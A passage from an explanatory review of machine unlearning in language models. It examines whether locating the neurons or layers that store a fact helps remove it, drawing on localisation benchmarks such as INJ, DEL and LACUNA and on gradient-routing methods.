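An experiment with the threshold, t, raises further doubt. When Agarwal and colleagues increased t from 0.1 to 1.0 for OLMo on LUME, performance rose except for a dip at 0.5. At t = 1.0 the stated rule selects no neurons, since none can score above the highest score in its layer. If performance did keep rising to that point, retraining attention alone worked best.

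The answers also show clear signs that the unlearning went too far. When asked about forgotten material, OLMo responded with a string of 16s, which a model that had never learned the facts would be unlikely to do. It also garbled one record it was meant to retain, changing "628 Ayrlie Water Road" to "628 Ayr16 Road".

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) combines pruning with retraining in vision-language models such as LLaVA. The aim is to forget a person's face while keeping the written facts about them, so the LLM stays frozen, as it does with SLUG. The method uses the selective-pruning score to prune neurons in the vision encoder and in the small network that connects it to the LLM, then retrains selected weights in those parts. An extra loss keeps the visual features of other people close to their original values.

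### Several concepts in one neuron

All these methods have trouble with neurons used for both the forget set and the retain set. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons can represent each concept as its own pattern of activation across several neurons. This works well enough if only a few concepts are usually present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks.

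Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. One way is to space the concepts evenly around a circle, with the two activations as coordinates. The last column shows how strong each concept's pattern would be after zeroing neuron A to remove "dog".

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Strength left without A |
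|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | 59% |
| River | −0.81 | −0.59 | 59% |
| Chair | 0.31 | −0.95 | 95% |

"Dog" disappears, but "heart" and "river" also lose about two-fifths of their strength. Worse, "apple" and "heart" now differ only in how strongly they activate neuron B, so later layers could easily confuse them. Removing the direction for "dog" happens to be the same edit in this example, and it has side effects because the five directions have to share a plane. With thousands of neurons, the directions have much more room to spread out, and an edit along a concept's own direction can do less damage than zeroing any one neuron.

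A neuron can also have several meanings without superposition, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. For example, two neurons might represent only two concepts, one with activations (1, 1) and the other with (1, −1). There are as many neurons as concepts, but zeroing either neuron still weakens both concepts. Pruning a neuron to remove one concept can therefore damage another whenever concepts don't line up with individual neurons, with or without superposition.

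In a small test of whether it helps to avoid shared neurons, Agarwal and colleagues compared two masks for SIMU. One included only neurons that were critical to the forget set alone, and the other added neurons critical to both the forget and retain sets. The second did slightly better, which suggests that leaving shared neurons alone isn't always the better choice when a method can retrain them.

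### Are neurons cleaner than people thought?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the standard view, which he had helped establish with earlier work on image models. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers mistook a more orderly process for arbitrary packing, and that a neuron branches out into related patterns as it develops during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

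Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job.

Even if the percentages are right, pruning would be less precise than they suggest. Zeroing a neuron removes its weak activations as well as its strong ones, and it removes both poles, which may have different functions. The essay describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. This neuron may count as having one main function, but a developer who switched it off to remove knowledge of the Titanic could also weaken the model's knowledge of steam engines.

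Other researchers have questioned the size of the change. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% of neurons in Cammarata's 2023 work can't be compared directly with the newer 90%. The 1.7% figure was for GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a newer estimate for that model of about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large increase, and better tools probably explain much of it.

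Other evidence suggests that neurons are a reasonable unit for studying LLMs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split activations into simpler parts. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) instead studies groups of neurons that activate together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered the model's behaviour better than features from sparse autoencoders. Related concepts reused some of the same combinations of neurons, so pruning a neuron from a shared combination would affect all the concepts that use it.

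#### One concept at a time, but many neurons per fact

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They did the work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are easier to interpret than people thought.

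A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still be active in unrelated contexts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Zeroing this neuron to remove knowledge of the hacking tool could also make the model worse at naming the Gospel's author, because pruning affects every context in which the neuron is active.

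Shone and Dunlap also found that breaking a model's recall of a fact typically meant altering many neurons. Most of these neurons stood for ideas connected with the fact, so a researcher can follow how the model recalls it. But switching off one neuron is unlikely to delete a fact. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, the fact may depend on a combination of them, and the model also needs each one for other facts.

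The companion post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), uses neurons to inspect models after unlearning and concludes that most of the methods tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that, in the models that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text after unlearning, and their output added noise that disrupted the answer. In some of the models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Unlearning had added the disruption at those few neurons, but they may never have stored the facts.

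## Whether editing located parameters works better than editing random ones

A few neurons can hide an answer without storing it, as Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest. It is therefore not obvious that finding where a model stores a fact helps anyone remove it. The case for local editing needs three premises:

1. The knowledge sits in a small share of the parameters.
2. Some method can find those parameters.
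3. Editing them removes the knowledge with less damage than editing others would.

A successful edit alone is weak evidence that locating the parameters helped, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere. More useful experiments include a control, in which researchers edit an equal number of random parameters or let the edit change any parameter. SLUG included one such control, a random-layer test on CLIP, and found that the choice of layer affected damage to the model's other abilities much more than it affected forgetting. Results for language models are more mixed.

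### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

The first serious test came from model editing, a neighbouring field that replaces one fact with another. For example, an edit might make a model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". ROME, a well-known editing method, changes the output matrix of one feed-forward block. It edits an early-to-middle layer because causal tracing, which KUDA later used, showed the largest average effects there.

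In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

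At layer 6, tracing results and editing success had a slightly negative correlation of −0.13. The correlation should be positive if tracing is a good guide to where to edit. In most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make the result look more decisive than it is, because ROME succeeded almost everywhere except the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' other tests are more convincing. They also used ordinary fine-tuning, which succeeded less uniformly, and tried several goals besides inserting a false fact, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. Across all these methods and goals, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

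They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can override what another has added. They also point out that tracing shows which hidden states carry the answer, while editing requires knowing which weights can change it.

This is evidence against using causal tracing to pick a layer for each fact, but a better method of finding the fact might have helped.

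### Random neurons do about as well as located ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, with 10% of TOFU's invented authors as the forget set. They treated each neuron's outgoing weights as one unit. In Geva and colleagues' account, these weights are the stored value.

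They ranked neurons with three existing methods. Activations selects neurons that contribute strongly to the forget answers. MemFlex selects neurons whose forget gradients are large and don't point the same way as their retain gradients, much as SLUG does for layers. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for likely harm to the retain set. They then applied NPO to either the top 10% of neurons or a random 10%.

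Comparing methods at one stopping point can be unfair, since one may have removed more knowledge but also done more damage. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions and measured the trade-off across them. Their measure of memory, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. The trade-off score below is the area under the resulting curve. The other score is TOFU's forget quality on a logarithmic scale, taken at the point where the model has lost 5% of its general performance. Higher is better for both, so −14 is better than −16.

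| Neurons edited | Trade-off, Llama | Forget quality, Llama | Trade-off, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random neurons had the best result in every column. MemFlex and WAGLE were not designed to rank whole neurons, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with WAGLE's original procedure, which ranks individual weights. Random weights still did slightly better, but that procedure updates 80% of the weights, so it is barely local.

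Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, report a similar pattern with a much smaller edit. They changed about 6 million weights, which in Llama 3 8B are the outgoing weights of roughly 1,500 neurons, or 0.3% of the model's neurons. They compared ten existing or simple selection methods on a dataset derived from TOFU, and random choice came third under both losses they tried. It did better than WAGLE, MemFlex and a score designed to find where the model stores the facts.

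#### Giving the editor the right answer

The ranking methods may just be bad at finding the knowledge, which would be a failure of the second premise. Lee and colleagues removed that possibility by deciding where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, updating all its parameters.
2. They picked a random 10% of neurons and taught the model the forget set by changing only those neurons' outgoing weights.
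3. They tried to unlearn the forget set by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

Editing the right neurons simulates perfect localisation. The table gives average trade-off scores over five runs. WGA is gradient ascent with more weight on tokens the model gives high probability, and DPO here trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know".

| Unlearning method | Llama, right neurons | Llama, other neurons | OLMo, right neurons | OLMo, other neurons |
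|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

No gap exceeds 0.007, and none is statistically significant. Forget quality varied more between runs, so a modest advantage for the right neurons could have gone undetected on that measure.

The formula for a feed-forward block suggests why other neurons can do the job. The block's output is a sum over neurons. If teaching the forget set changed the outgoing weights of a set of neurons T by Δvᵢ, it changed the output for input x by

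Σ_{i in T} f(x · kᵢ) Δvᵢ

Other neurons in the same block can cancel the change by adding the opposite amount, as long as they are active on the forget text. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer, so each random 10% includes about 1,400 in a typical layer, which gives many neurons that could do this. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by training each set of neurons to reproduce the block outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The wrong neurons reproduced them about as well as the right ones.

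When unlearning cancels a memory by editing other neurons, the neurons that store it are unchanged, so everything the model learned about the forgotten authors is still in its weights. Lee and colleagues score only the model's outputs, where cancelling a memory looks the same as deleting it. Their experiment is strong evidence that location matters little for *suppressing* a fact, but it can't show that location is irrelevant to erasing one.

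### Editing the look-up instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using harder tests of forgetting. They accept Hase and colleagues' criticism of causal tracing but think it applies to one family of methods. Causal tracing looks for parts of the model with a large effect on the output. Those parts may only extract a fact, in the form the question requires, after earlier layers have looked it up. Breaking the extraction stops one kind of answer, but the model may still reach the fact by another route when the question is worded differently.

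The researchers used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and facts about whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football. To find where the models look up the sport, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict it from the hidden state after each layer. The probe's accuracy rose steeply between about layers 2 and 8, so they concluded that the feed-forward blocks in those layers do the look-up. A probe wouldn't work for CounterFact, the set of general facts that Hase and colleagues used, because the answers don't fall into a few categories that it could learn. For those facts, the researchers first identified the parts of the model that write the answer directly to the output, and then the feed-forward blocks that supply those parts.

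They fine-tuned only the chosen parts. This table shows the results of trying to make the model forget every basketball player's sport. The multiple-choice column gives the share of those facts that the model still answered correctly in a format not used during unlearning.

| Parts edited | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up blocks | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
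| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Editing the parameters located by attribution patching appears to work perfectly in the original format, but the model still picks the right sport three-quarters of the time when given a list of options.

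The advantage over an unrestricted edit is much smaller. Guessing among four sports would give 25%, so at both 11.0% and 19.6% the model picks the right answer less often than if it knew nothing. Editing all the feed-forward blocks came closest to the 25% expected from guessing, and it requires no search for the look-up stage. The random parts were also at a disadvantage, because Guo and colleagues edited them with the learning rate tuned for causal tracing, even though they found that the best rate depended heavily on which parts they edited.

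In their main experiments, they gave 16 or 64 chosen athletes a new, wrong sport. The look-up edit had a clearer lead here, beating the other main approaches by more than 40% at giving the new answer in multiple-choice form. They also retrained the edited models on half of the forgotten athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% after the look-up edit. Using probes, they also found that the early layers still represented the old sport almost perfectly after causal-tracing edits.

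But on the relearning test, Guo and colleagues describe random and unrestricted edits as competitive with the look-up edit. The 63% is therefore better evidence that causal tracing is weak than that looking for the look-up stage works well. The test also worked for only one of their tasks. When they had changed every player of a sport, relearning half of the players naturally restored the rest, and with CounterFact no edited model recovered more than 7%.

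A further experiment helps to explain why restricting the edit might make it more thorough. A mask trained to switch off about 6 million weights anywhere in the model removed 1.3% of the weights in the attention heads that extract facts, but only 0.1% of those in the look-up blocks. Training apparently changes the output in whatever way is easiest, and confining the edit to the look-up blocks prevents it from changing the attention heads instead.

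### Do the important parts move during the edit?

Even if the right parameters are located in the original model, their locations may go out of date because unlearning changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how task circuits changed in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B throughout fine-tuning. A task's circuit is the set of weight matrices and connections that matter most to the model's output on that task. The circuits shifted even for questions the model had answered perfectly from the start, and their attention components changed much more than their feed-forward ones.

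Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of training Mistral-7B on arithmetic and four other tasks while preserving its ability to answer science questions. One updated everything, one updated the 800 components in the original circuit (about a fifth of the total), and one updated 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices. Updating either set of 800 worked better than updating everything, but updating the circuit was not substantially better than updating random components. They think the benefit comes from having fewer parameters to train, and that the original circuit leaves out components that would have become important.

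For unlearning, they compared biology questions from WMDP with induction. Induction is the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They measured forgetting as one minus accuracy on the target, and retention as accuracy on the science questions.

| Target | Components updated | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
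| WMDP biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP biology | Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Original circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit helped a little with biology and hardly at all with induction. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the feed-forward blocks, which dominate factual tasks and change less, so the original localisation stays roughly accurate. They call the reported success of localisation an "illusion of effectiveness" because researchers mostly test it on factual tasks.

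"Illusion" seems too strong, because most unlearning requests concern facts, and a method that works only for facts would still be useful. The more serious problem is that the benefit is small, about two points on each measure. The explanation also fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' results. Localisation should help most with TOFU facts in feed-forward neurons, but it didn't help there.

One experiment more directly supports the idea that the original circuit becomes outdated during training. Chen and colleagues trained the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the finished model, then started again and trained only those components. This worked better than training the original circuit. The method isn't practical because it requires the full training run first, but the result suggests a better choice of components existed.

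*CLUE* (2025), an earlier unlearning method from the same lead author, offers related evidence. After unlearning, fewer neurons served both the forget and retain sets, and more served only the forget set. The edit had partly changed the structure that the method used to choose its targets.

### The best place to store a fact and the best place to edit it

Qian and colleagues tested the second premise separately from the third in Qwen2.5-7B. They taught the model invented facts through known sets of parameters, then built a score to identify which set had received each fact. The score was correct in 17 of 18 pairs. They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO in two ways, by changing the model's own weights or by training LoRA, a small set of extra matrices added to the model. LoRA gave the better result for 35 facts. The better place to edit a fact matched the place where the model stored it in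 only 17 of the 36 cases.

That last figure is probably close to half because LoRA succeeded almost every time. If the model stored half of the facts in each place and one type of edit almost always worked better, the better edit would match the storage site about half the time, regardless of which facts were stored where. The experiment shows that the type of edit can matter more than the storage site. It is weaker evidence about choosing between neurons, where both options would be the same type of edit.

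Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by what the planned update would do. For each neuron, they use gradients to predict how updating its outgoing weights would affect forgetting (F), the retain set (R), other protected behaviour (P) and unrelated text (N). The score is

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

where ε is a small constant. Suppose updating neuron A would produce 5 units of forgetting and 4 of harm to the retain set, and neuron B would produce 3 and 0.5. If both would have an effect of 1 on unrelated text and P is zero, A scores about 1 and B about 2.5. Neuron A has more to do with the forget set, but B is the better one to edit.

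The best neurons to edit also depend on the loss. Qian and colleagues chose neurons for the same data under NPO and under SimNPO, a variant that doesn't refer back to the original model. The two sets had an overlap score of 0.143, which means they shared only about a quarter of their neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has one right place to edit.

The new score still did little better than choosing neurons at random, leading by 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO. It led WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298. These figures combine results from separate sets of runs, so the small leads over random selection may mean nothing. Qian and colleagues also let the method replace up to 10% of its neurons after 160 of 200 training steps, in case the original choice had gone out of date. This added 0.002 under NPO and 0.005 under SimNPO. Outdated choices may therefore be a minor problem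 when removing facts, though such a late change had little time to help.

### Layers matter more than individual neurons

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers chose random neurons or random layers. Lee and colleagues chose random neurons from across the whole model, so every layer that had stored the facts also contained chosen neurons that could cancel them. Randomly chosen layers may miss the ones that stored the facts, so location matters more in that case. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tested removing people's identities from LLaVA-1.5. Updating the feed-forward blocks that causal tracing ranked highest caused substantial forgetting with little damage. Updating middle-ranked blocks caused too little forgetting, and updating random layers caused forgetting only when the knowledge meant to be kept also collapsed.

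This need not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing could predict the best layer for each separate fact. Tracing may still identify a generally good region, and they found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal. But tracing should be combined with other evidence. In LLaVA, attention had a strong tracing peak, yet updating it barely reduced the model's knowledge. Fang and colleagues similarly found that KUDA balanced forgetting and retention better in layers where tracing favoured the feed-forward blocks than where it favoured attention.

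Differences in how the studies measured forgetting explain another part of the conflict. When Guo and colleagues replaced facts with new answers, every choice of parts to edit did about equally well in the format used for training, and clear differences appeared only under harder tests, such as multiple-choice questions, probes and retraining. Lee and colleagues used none of these tests, so one of their two edits may have removed the facts more deeply than the other despite the equal scores. They also worked with facts about invented authors, added in a short round of fine-tuning, while the athletes' sports came from the original training and may be more deeply embedded.

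Some of the variation may come from the models themselves. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) changed only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. Models that represented the forget and retain knowledge more separately gave a better trade-off with all three algorithms tested. A located edit can spare other knowledge only if the model represents it separately from the knowledge being removed.

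Nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another therefore shows only whether they agree, so it fixes the storage location before training the model on the data.

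## Tests in models where the storage location is known

Researchers can know where a model stores a text if they choose some parameters and let only those change while the model learns it. They can then check whether a removal method finds or edits those parameters. A developer can go further and confine dangerous knowledge to chosen parameters throughout training, then set those parameters to zero.

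### INJ: finding the neurons that store a sentence

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built a test called INJ, for injection. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known only in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their GPT-2 and Pythia models were trained on older text, so they couldn't have seen these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly.

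Five methods then tried to find the neurons. One ranks them by activation, and another uses the same kind of score as DEPN. Zero-Out switches neurons off one at a time and measures the effect. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask over all the neurons together. Chen, Hu and colleagues later used the Hard Concrete technique to find privacy neurons.

All five methods did far better than random choice, and the two mask-learning methods did best. When 0.1% of a model's neurons stored the sentence and each method could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the neurons that stored it in three of the four models. Random choice would find about 0.5% of them.

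A method that scores 80% can still select many wrong neurons. In a model with 300,000 feed-forward neurons, roughly the number in GPT-2 XL, it would select 1,500 at this setting. These would include 240 of the 300 neurons that store the sentence, so a developer who zeroed all 1,500 would also switch off 1,260 that don't store it.

The test is also easier than finding an ordinary memory, because training a few hundred neurons on one sentence until the model memorizes it probably leaves a stronger trace than training on that sentence among billions of others. But some of the chosen neurons may not have contributed to the memory, so a method could lose points for correctly leaving them out. Chang and colleagues think this explains little, because the model is more likely to need all the chosen neurons when there are fewer of them, and every method scored higher in that case.

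### DEL: what else disappears

The companion test, DEL, uses text that the models memorised in their original training. Nobody knows where that text is stored, so Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the text the models could no longer reproduce. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing 0.5% of neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target text | GPT-2 XL, other memorised text | Pythia-6.9B, target text | Pythia-6.9B, other memorised text |
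|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DEPN-style score | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods clearly find neurons that matter for the target. But the models originally reproduced these texts almost word for word, so even after the best edit they must still have predicted about two-fifths of the tokens correctly. The methods that removed most of the target also did the most damage to other memorised text, especially in Pythia. Pythia's perplexity on ordinary text rose by only about 0.5, so a standard check of general ability would have missed most of this damage.

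Zeroing the neurons for one postal address in GPT-2 XL also made the model worse at other addresses, and similar overlap appeared between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may be too crude to separate these texts, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. If the neurons are shared, even a perfect search couldn't find a set used for only one address.

Chang and colleagues also compared zeroing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with zeroing the same number in a single layer. Zeroing the spread-out neurons removed much more of the target text. The one exception was a layer near the input, where zeroing neurons badly damaged all the memorised text. This is evidence that a memorised passage is not held in one layer, at least in this model.

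### LACUNA: do unlearning methods change the right weights?

INJ and DEL evaluate methods for finding neurons, but not unlearning itself. *LACUNA* puts invented personal details into known weights, then tests whether unlearning methods change those weights.

The researchers started from two partly trained language models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the two sets were stored in different places.

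When training could change only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the details well enough to use. Even at 5%, the models memorised less than when training could change every weight. The final tests therefore included only people whose details the model could reproduce, with 100 to forget and 100 to keep for each of four kinds of detail: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driving licence numbers.

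#### The methods and their scores

The researchers tested three existing methods. SimNPO can change the whole model, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts to change, and AlphaEdit changes feed-forward output matrices in layers chosen based on earlier causal-tracing work. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, but changes only the weights known to store the forget set.

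The localisation score is the chance that a weight from the right set shows more sign of editing than a weight from elsewhere. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers tried many ways of detecting an edit and gave each method its best result. These are the results for email addresses:

| Model | Method | Forget tokens still correct | Retain tokens still correct | Change in MMLU, points | Localisation score |
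|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

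None of the existing methods did meaningfully better than chance at targeting the right weights, and the other three kinds of detail gave almost the same scores. Good forgetting didn't depend on targeting them precisely. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle on the forget set with a localisation score of exactly 0.5. SimNPO badly damaged the larger model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, although its other results look good.

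OracleGrad's localisation score is high only because it was restricted to editing the known storage location. It uses one of the simplest losses in the field, yet it made the model forget email addresses at least as thoroughly as the more elaborate methods did, and it preserved performance on the retain set.

The localisation test is very hard for methods that choose whole components, because the researchers scattered the storing weights at random and every large matrix contains about the same share of them. A method that edits one matrix evenly will score about 0.5 whichever matrix it picks. The researchers also measured precision within the edited components and found no improvement, but there may have been little to detect, because a simple classifier had barely been able to tell the masked weights from the others.

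Ordinary training may store facts in a more orderly way than in *LACUNA*. In early trials, the researchers also assigned whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorised the details about equally well. A version of *LACUNA* built that way would be a fairer test of methods that select neurons.

#### Does precision make unlearning harder to undo?

The researchers next tried to recover the forgotten details by briefly training each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people. These people were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, but the model had memorised their details. The researchers then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had at least one detail revealed.

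Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many of the email addresses they were meant to forget. Those edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. The researchers take this as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge while imprecise ones hide it. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented leaks as well as OracleGrad did, even though its localisation score was near random. The few licence numbers that leaked belonged to the same people under both methods, which suggests that some details are hard to remove.

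OracleGrad also uses a different loss from the other methods, so location isn't the only possible reason for its resistance. A cleaner experiment would run OracleGrad once on the right weights and once on an equal number of wrong ones, then try to recover the facts from both models. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with neurons and found no difference in the outputs, but they didn't try to recover the facts. *LACUNA* tests recovery but doesn't include the control with wrong weights. It is therefore plausible but unproven that changing the right weights makes unlearning last.

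### Gradient routing: choosing the location during training

*LACUNA* suggests that, for sensitive data, it may be better to confine memories to chosen parts of a model during training than to search for them later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general way to do this by blocking some of the learning signal that each training text sends back through the network.

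Ordinary training works out how the loss L depends on an activation v by adding up the effects of v on every later part u that uses it. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a mask value m:

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ m(v, u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

Setting m = 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. Where m = 0, the signal stops and doesn't update the weights behind that point. The mask depends on the text, so biology text, for example, can train one region while other text trains the rest. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions during training. These masks are unrelated to Forsaken's mask gradient.

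For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the forget set to those neurons, and then delete them. On selected forget tokens, they also reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. A few steps of training on the retain set then repair some of the damage.

#### Why not just leave the data out?

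Anyone who can label the forget set could also remove it before training, so routing is useful mainly when the labels are incomplete. Once training on labelled examples has built useful features in the chosen region, the model can also use those features on unlabelled examples of the same kind. It then makes smaller errors on the unlabelled examples, so there is less pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

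In one test, researchers routed a single word, "California", to one coordinate of the vectors that pass between layers. After training, words that had not been routed, such as "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas", were also closely aligned with that coordinate.

One test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands in the forget set. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones did, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. The model also became worse at the stories it was meant to keep, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

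With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage, routing was only as robust as RMU, which edits an ordinary trained model. Knowing which neurons to delete was therefore not enough to make the removal last in this test.

Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons increased perplexity about fivefold on biology text from WMDP, but about sevenfold on general web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts. At the best point in that retraining, perplexity was still about 20% above its original level on biology text, but only 3% above it on general text. The deletion had a modest selective effect,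 though retraining on two texts is a weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

### Selective gradient masking: a tighter version

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found two problems with the original masks. Blocking the learning signal at a neuron's activation changes what all the earlier layers learn. It also doesn't protect the neuron's outgoing weights, because their learning signal comes from the block's output and doesn't pass through the blocked point. Forget text can therefore still change the outgoing weights of neurons that the developer plans to keep.

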